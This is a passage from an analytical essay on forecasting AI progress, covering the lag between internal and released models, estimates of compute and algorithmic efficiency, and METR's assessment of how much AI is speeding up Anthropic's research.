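| Greenblatt, start of April | A bit over 1 hour | A bit below 2 hours |
| Greenblatt, after the announcement | Not revised | About 2.5 hours |
| METR, February to March | About 1.5 hours | 3 to 4 hours |

*Estimated 80% time horizons.*

Greenblatt's first estimates were inconsistent with each other, like Richardson's pressures and winds, and his revised ones may be too. Opus 4.6 has an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, eight more months of progress would raise that to about five and a half hours, more than twice his estimate of 2.5 hours. His estimates of eight months and 2.5 hours agree only if the 80% time horizon doubles about every seven months. Forecasting AI Futures puts the doubling time at about six and a half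 months over the longer trend, but at three to four months since 2024.

METR's figure of 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview falls between the two, though its interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours includes both. It implies a lead over Opus 4.6 of about five months. METR had measured it before Greenblatt wrote his post but had not yet published it. The error in his first estimate was fairly small, given that he could not test the models. At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference between two hours and three is about two months of progress.

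Greenblatt also estimated how well internal models did ordinary work, which outsiders can check even less easily. He imagined choosing engineering tasks at random from inside Anthropic, weighted by value, and giving them either to the best internal model or to an engineer who knew that part of the code. He first estimated that the model did the better job about half the time on tasks that would take the engineer five hours, and later raised the five hours to six and a half. On METR's tidier tasks, the figure at the same success rate was 17.4 hours.

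### Reasons to hold models back or release them

The lag depends on developers' decisions, which could change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives some evidence about what to expect. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and nonprofits.

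The interviewers asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company or government action. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 17 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

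| Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Competitors would benefit from using them | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 |
| Others could misuse or copy them | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Governments might step in | 7 |
| Some companies value openness or depend on sales | 6 |
| Customers have valuable uses that developers lack | 4 |
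| Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

A company can use a chip either to serve customers or to run its own research. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. If so, the company should keep the chips for itself unless customers will pay more than $1,000,000 for the same computing.

A PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to train cheaper models for customers, a method known as *distillation*. The public would then have weaker models than the company for as long as it worked this way. A startup founder thought instead that people overestimate the chance of companies keeping their best models secret, because companies have to raise around $20 billion a year and need to show investors growing revenue.

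These counts are only a rough guide. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and most did not take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and professional contacts. An AI model sorted the answers about release into categories, and one author identified the recurring reasons alone, with no second reader to check the counts.

Anthropic gave security as its main reason for restricting Mythos Preview six months later. Its concern was misuse, which the researchers had mentioned less often than competition or computing power. The company's later release of Fable 5 with safeguards fits that explanation, but competition and computing power may also have contributed. Greenblatt described Mythos as substantially more expensive to run than earlier models, and Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) and $125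 per million output tokens.

### Does competition keep the gap small?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described a leading AI company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In a February 2026 review of the scenario, the group put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader commented that the public now seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff, and one of the forecasters who wrote the review agreed. The reader pointed out that Opus 4.6 came out less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and reasoned that Anthropic probably did not have Opus 4.6 when it released Opus 4.5. The reader said this was a guess.

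Competition plausibly keeps the lag short. If a company is two months ahead of its rivals but holds its best model back for six months, its rivals can sell a better model than it does for the last four, and it will lose customers.

Competition limits the lag only if rivals release their models. If every leading company reaches the same dangerous ability at about the same time and decides not to release it, or if all of them are short of computing power, none loses customers to the others and the lag can grow. The lag also depends on which company is ahead. Greenblatt thought it possible that Anthropic's best public models were already more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones. In that case, OpenAI's release schedule would not affect the gap between the best public model and the best unreleased one.

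The reader's estimate of one month and METR's implied three and a half to five months may both be right for their dates. The gap grows when a developer finishes a much better model and shrinks when it releases one. METR's comparison covers the weeks around 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, so it probably measured the gap near its widest. For spring 2026, a lag of about four months fits METR's 80% time horizons, the scores of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and the 15 weeks until Fable 5. All three concern the same model, so they are weak evidence about other developers or other times. The interval of nearly seven weeks for Mythos 5.2 suggests that one month is too short for the strongest recent models.

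Changes in the lag also distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose ability doubles every 3.6 months and the lag grows from two months to six over a year. The public sees eight months of progress in those 12 months, so the apparent doubling time rises to 5.4 months. If the lag shrinks back to two months over the next year, the public sees 16 months of progress, and the apparent doubling time falls to 2.7 months. Released models followed this pattern to some extent in 2026. In April, Opus 4.7 was on the old trend, while Mythos Preview was already well above that trend. Fable 5, released to the public in June, was in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anyone tracking only released models would have dated the jump to June, although Anthropic's staff had been using such a model since February.

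## How much compute goes into AI, and how fast are algorithms improving?

Developers can keep the size of a training run secret, but they can't hide all of the equipment behind it. Somebody has to buy, house, power and cool the chips, so outsiders can estimate compute from company accounts, building permits and satellite images. Better algorithms leave no such traces, so researchers mostly estimate algorithmic progress as the share of AI models' improvement that compute doesn't explain.

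### Counting chips

Epoch AI counts AI chips in *H100-equivalents*. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations per second. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. The measure relies on the top speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and chips get closer to those speeds on some jobs than on others.

To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI splits the company's revenue by chip model, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides by estimated prices. If one model brought in $9 billion in a quarter and sold for about $30,000, Nvidia shipped about 300,000 of them. If the price was $25,000, it shipped 360,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals in which the top is mostly about twice the bottom. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company has also disclosed some of its shipments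 directly.

The least reliable figures are for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built for Anthropic hold 1.3 million second-generation Trainium chips, and assumes that this is about half of all such chips in use, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Amazon disclosed having deployed 1.4 million in total by early 2026. Unless the two documents count different things, either the 1.3 million is too high or Anthropic had more than 90% of the chips.

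Amazon's chips are a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024 (about 2.5-fold growth a year), after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

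### Counting fans

Satellite images give a second estimate that doesn't depend on sales figures. AI chips produce so much heat that most data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, and the number and size of its fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove. Epoch AI modelled this relationship using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The flow of cooling water listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

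Air-quality permits can also help in estimating a data centre's peak power. In the United States, a data centre normally needs one for its diesel backup generators, and their combined capacity is often close to that peak. This check is becoming less useful because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

The next step is to convert power into chips. Suppose a building supplies 100 MW to its computers. An Nvidia GB200 chip uses about 2.09 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so the building could hold about 48,000 of them, with the computing power of 121,000 H100s. If the chips are H100s, which use about 1.45 kilowatts each, the building could hold only about 69,000. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a building contains and infers them from what the owner was buying at the time. A wrong guess would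 change the compute estimate by a factor of almost 1.8, even if the power estimate was right.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger mistakes. Its researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

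On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells it to companies instead of publishing it.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also tracks the largest site, currently SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

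### From a company's chips to one training run

Companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta divide their own chips between AI research and the rest of their business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer used.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
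|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

*Compute used for AI research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.*

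Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the company's own figures for its power capacity, which were 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It converts these to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time, then checks the result against what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. For the end of 2025 the two methods nearly agree, with the power figures giving 1.74 million chips and the spending figures 1.64 million. For the end of 2024 they give 384,000 and 506,000. That difference is well within the error ranges, but it has a large effect on the estimated growth in OpenAI's compute during 2025, which is about 4.5-fold according to the power figures and 3.2-fold according to the spending figures.

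The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how they saw its rival. That figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips.

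Even if we knew exactly how much compute a company used, we would not know how much went into a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Estimating the compute used in a training run requires knowing how many chips it used, their top speed, how long the run lasted, and what fraction of that speed the chips reached. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at a third of their top speed would do about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the developer publishes only the number of chips, outsiders have to guess the duration and the efficiency, and an error in either changes the estimate proportionally.

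That total happens to be close to the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. Epoch AI's counts of large models include only publicly announced ones whose compute it can estimate, so a secret run larger than Grok 4's could be missing from its data.

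Outsiders sometimes know little more about the newest models than their price. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggested to some that it was about five times as large. A commenter on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research guessed its size from the memory of the Google chips that might run it. But prices also depend on what customers will pay and how much compute the developer can spare, and a model's size doesn't determine how long the developer trained it.

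### How to measure an algorithm's progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and compare how much compute it takes to reach it in different years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, training a model to that accuracy took 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. They thought this might understate progress, because it doesn't count new abilities that earlier models couldn't have reached with a practical amount of compute.

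The same method works for language models. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and progress in training small models may differ from progress in training large ones.

Too few frontier models reach the same score with known amounts of compute to estimate algorithmic progress reliably. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

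Researchers therefore often fit a curve to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, use

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $C$ is a model's ability on their combined scale, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is how much ability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within one generation use the same methods at different sizes. The average estimate was 0.168.

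The ability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 of this, which leaves 0.28 for better algorithms. Getting that 0.28 from compute alone would take $e^{0.28/0.168}$, or about 5.3, times as much compute. The researchers' fit left slightly more for algorithms, 0.30, which is equivalent to increasing compute about sixfold a year.

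The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on $k$, which measures how much compute raises ability. The smaller $k$ is, the more of the gain in ability must have come from algorithms. The Llama 2 models give a $k$ of 0.20 and an improvement by a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

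The best-known estimate is an older one from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a similar curve to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of nearly three each year. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that yearly factor, or a halving time of 2 to 20 months.

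Ho's essay compares this with several newer estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Scher (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
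| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across three model families) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The first four mostly describe *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's guess also includes *post-training*, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Developers have published very little data on post-training compute. All five point to rapid progress, but they are not independent because they rely on overlapping data and similar assumptions.

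### Gains that appear only at scale

These methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade.

Together, the tested inventions made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their individual gains would give 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for the inventions that couldn't be tested raised the total to about 76 times. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000 times, about 290 times larger.

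Most of the missing gain may come from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one piece at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Developers began to switch around 2017, and the change matters more as models grow. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a gap of several hundred times. Together with other changes, this makes the total gain about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

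According to Ho, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, but the trend is extrapolated to 2023 runs that used 1.3 × 10²², over 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether algorithmic gains depend on scale and found the effect negligible. But they fitted historical data, in which larger models are usually newer, so the effects of scale and time are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues varied scale and algorithm separately, which is a better test, though only on small models.

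If they are right, algorithmic progress has no single rate. In their example, developers train ever-larger models with one fixed algorithm, a Transformer made of many specialised parts. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year because the models keep getting larger, even though nobody has invented anything new, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who took the 63% as the rate of invention would expect that growth to continue after compute stopped growing, but it would fall to zero.

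### Better data, costly experiments and secret methods

Some of the gain comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with every combination of one year's published methods and one year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

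The study's models were also small. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Many improvements in methods also keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't show. The study used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, so the figures might differ a lot for programming or mathematics. The combined improvement was only 1.57 times a year, about half the 2024 estimate.

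In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from data. The distinction matters because developers can run out of good text, while ideas have no obvious limit of that kind. Distillation can also hide compute, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

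Experiments use compute as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, saying that companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training methods work best. Some ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, so developers need large tests too. If algorithmic progress depends on such experiments, a chip shortage would slow both that progress and the growth of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

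The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". A company with the largest training runs may also have the best unpublished methods, so gains from those methods could be mistaken for gains from compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, one of the researchers in the table, calculated that errors of this kind could mean true progress was up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

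### What is left after subtracting compute

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and all that outsiders know about training compute is that it grows between three and five times. Dividing the first figure by the second, algorithms account for

$$\frac{10}{5} = 2 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10}{3} \approx 3.3$$

times a year. The range of three to five is realistic, since the two estimates of OpenAI's growth in 2025 were 3.2 and 4.5.

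After four years, the gain from algorithms would be 16-fold at the low end and 123-fold at the high end. The split between compute and algorithms matters to a forecast once the growth rate of either changes. If the growth of training compute fell to 2.5 times a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow fivefold a year at the low end and 8.3-fold at the high end.

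The tenfold figure is uncertain too, because nobody measures effective compute directly. If it lies between 8 and 12.5, algorithms could contribute a factor of 1.6 to 4.2.

Combining two estimates of the same quantity reduces the error, but subtracting one estimate from another increases it. In the airport example, combining estimates with typical errors of 2 °C and 1 °C gave one with a typical error of 0.9 °C. The difference between them would have a typical error of 2.2 °C (√(4 + 1)). Dividing effective compute by training compute to estimate the contribution of algorithms has the same problem, because dividing two numbers means subtracting their logarithms. If effective compute is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and training compute by a factor of 1.3, the estimate for algorithms is typically off by a factor of 1.6.

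The remainder also includes everything that the other estimates missed. If a developer used twice as much compute as outsiders think, its algorithms will look twice as good. If it tuned a model to do well on benchmarks, that will also count as algorithmic progress. Economists have long had this difficulty with the *Solow residual*, which they often treat as a measure of technology. It is the part of economic growth left over after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital.

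Estimates of how much better algorithms contributed to Claude Mythos depend heavily on a guess about its compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought the most likely explanations for its six-month jump over Opus 4.6 were chance or an unusually large training run, though he couldn't rule out faster research. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, six months of progress is about 0.275 units of ability. With their average $k$, five times the compute would add 0.27 units, nearly the whole jump. If the price partly reflected scarcity and Anthropic used only twice the compute, that would add 0.12 units, leaving more than half of the jump to be explained by better algorithms.

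## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Todd gave faster research as one possible explanation for the jump to Claude Mythos. Public estimates of compute can't confirm or rule this out, because when AI speeds up a developer's researchers, outsiders see only that its algorithms have improved. The evidence about why they improved is internal to the developer, and METR saw a good deal of it at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

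### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. As Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so they relied on Anthropic's records and what its staff told them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

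Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted a trend to the scores and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the result depends on how the analysis is done.

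| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes partly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter most for the newest models, which have nearly solved many of the benchmarks.

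METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its trend is probably the better guide. Other developers may also have sped up less. A forecaster has to choose between these figures, because a year at 1.4 times the old pace brings about 17 months of progress, and a year at 1.9 times brings about 23.

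### Leaving out the unreleased models

The answer also depends on whether the analysis includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the scores of internal models continue along the steeper line. This makes it hard to believe that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and then rose at the old rate, as someone who looks only at public models can argue. He adds that the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times.

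This is much like a data-withholding experiment. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The change in the shape of the trend matters more. If ability jumps by six months of progress and then grows at the old pace, it will have gained 30 months of progress after two years. If the pace doubles permanently instead, it will have gained 48.

METR could place models that the public never used on its timeline because it knew when they became available to most of Anthropic's staff. When a weather centre withholds satellite data, it chooses what to leave out, and a few days later it can score the forecasts made with and without that data. In METR's case, Anthropic chose which scores to share, and it will take at least months of new models to show which trend was right.

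### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the extra, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the AI-driven speed-up would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. METR's plausible range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.1 even if the 80% is exactly right.

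The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Most of AI's contribution seems to come from helping people do more. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

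A steeper trend does not by itself show that AI is speeding up research. The faster progress that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics began around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. This training method may have produced the acceleration without AI doing any of the research. If Anthropic's progress followed the same pattern, METR's comparison period already contains some of the faster growth, and 1.9 understates the change. But METR also listed an unusually slow baseline among the reasons that its estimate might be too high.

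### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the published assessment, so METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers therefore have METR's conclusion but not most of the observations behind it. Mowshowitz infers that the index is only the part of the argument METR could publish, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, since METR relied more on the redacted evidence than on the index. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

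Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic offered one team member a job during talks with the company. The member turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

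### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's statements about its speed-up show how much a redaction can hide. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

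In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems.

The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate for the speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

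Both versions are consistent with a central estimate just under 2. But someone who read only the public version, which left out the number, could have supposed that the speed-up was 1.2, far below the company's own estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

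In April, Anthropic described its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In early November, it said in the documents for its stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the speedup. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it was preparing for what could be the biggest share offering ever, and that its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Investors may like fast progress, but a company that crosses its own safety threshold may face awkward questions. Outsiders can't tell which of these, if either, affected the wording.

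### Developers' own estimates

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up may be unreliable, because people can misjudge even whether it makes them faster or slower. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

The trial used the tools of early 2025, so its result doesn't describe the present. METR tried to repeat the experiment, but Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the work on time horizons, reports that developers' preference for using AI had become so strong that METR could not run the randomised trial. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and refuse to work without it, while the others gain nothing. Only the others would take part, and the trial would find that AI makes no difference.

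The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In a survey of engineers and researchers by METR (2026), the typical participant thought that AI tools had made them three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People who work faster also take on tasks that are less useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing a whole project's statistics for a single check. Participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

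Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026 the median estimate in an internal survey was that AI had raised output fourfold. In October, staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey, saying that it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

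Ryan Greenblatt was also sceptical of the fourfold figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the figure would mean literally. Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt calls this a fourfold *serial labour acceleration* and thought it very unlikely. As of April, he estimated the overall speed-up at only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

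### Eight times as much code

People are less likely to misremember output than speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He began with the *Cobb-Douglas* formula, which economists often use to describe how two inputs combine:

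$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work researchers do, and $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half and the amount of other work stayed the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa found that dropping this assumption hardly changes the answer. If other work holds researchers back, they will shift time to it, so eight times as much code means each hour of coding has become 23 times as productive. Research output is then 2.75 times as high. If researchers can easily replace other work with code, they will spend nearly all their time coding. Each hour of coding is then only 4.2 times as productive, and research output is 3.07 times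 as high.

The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than difficult code, the gain in research output falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If the middle of that range, 1.83, applies to Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the gain is 1.8 to 2.1 times.

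Kwa's best guess was a speedup of about 2.5 times from coding tools alone, as of July. He assumed that AI gave no help with other work, which makes the estimate low. He also assumed that researchers divided their time sensibly, which may be wrong if some simply enjoy writing code with AI. He says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

The share of research that AI does is also hard to turn into a speed-up. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such figure, which the company published in September. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people still have to supervise it.

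### From twice the progress to nine times the labour

Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because their labour is only one of its inputs. Cotra works out how much faster in two steps.

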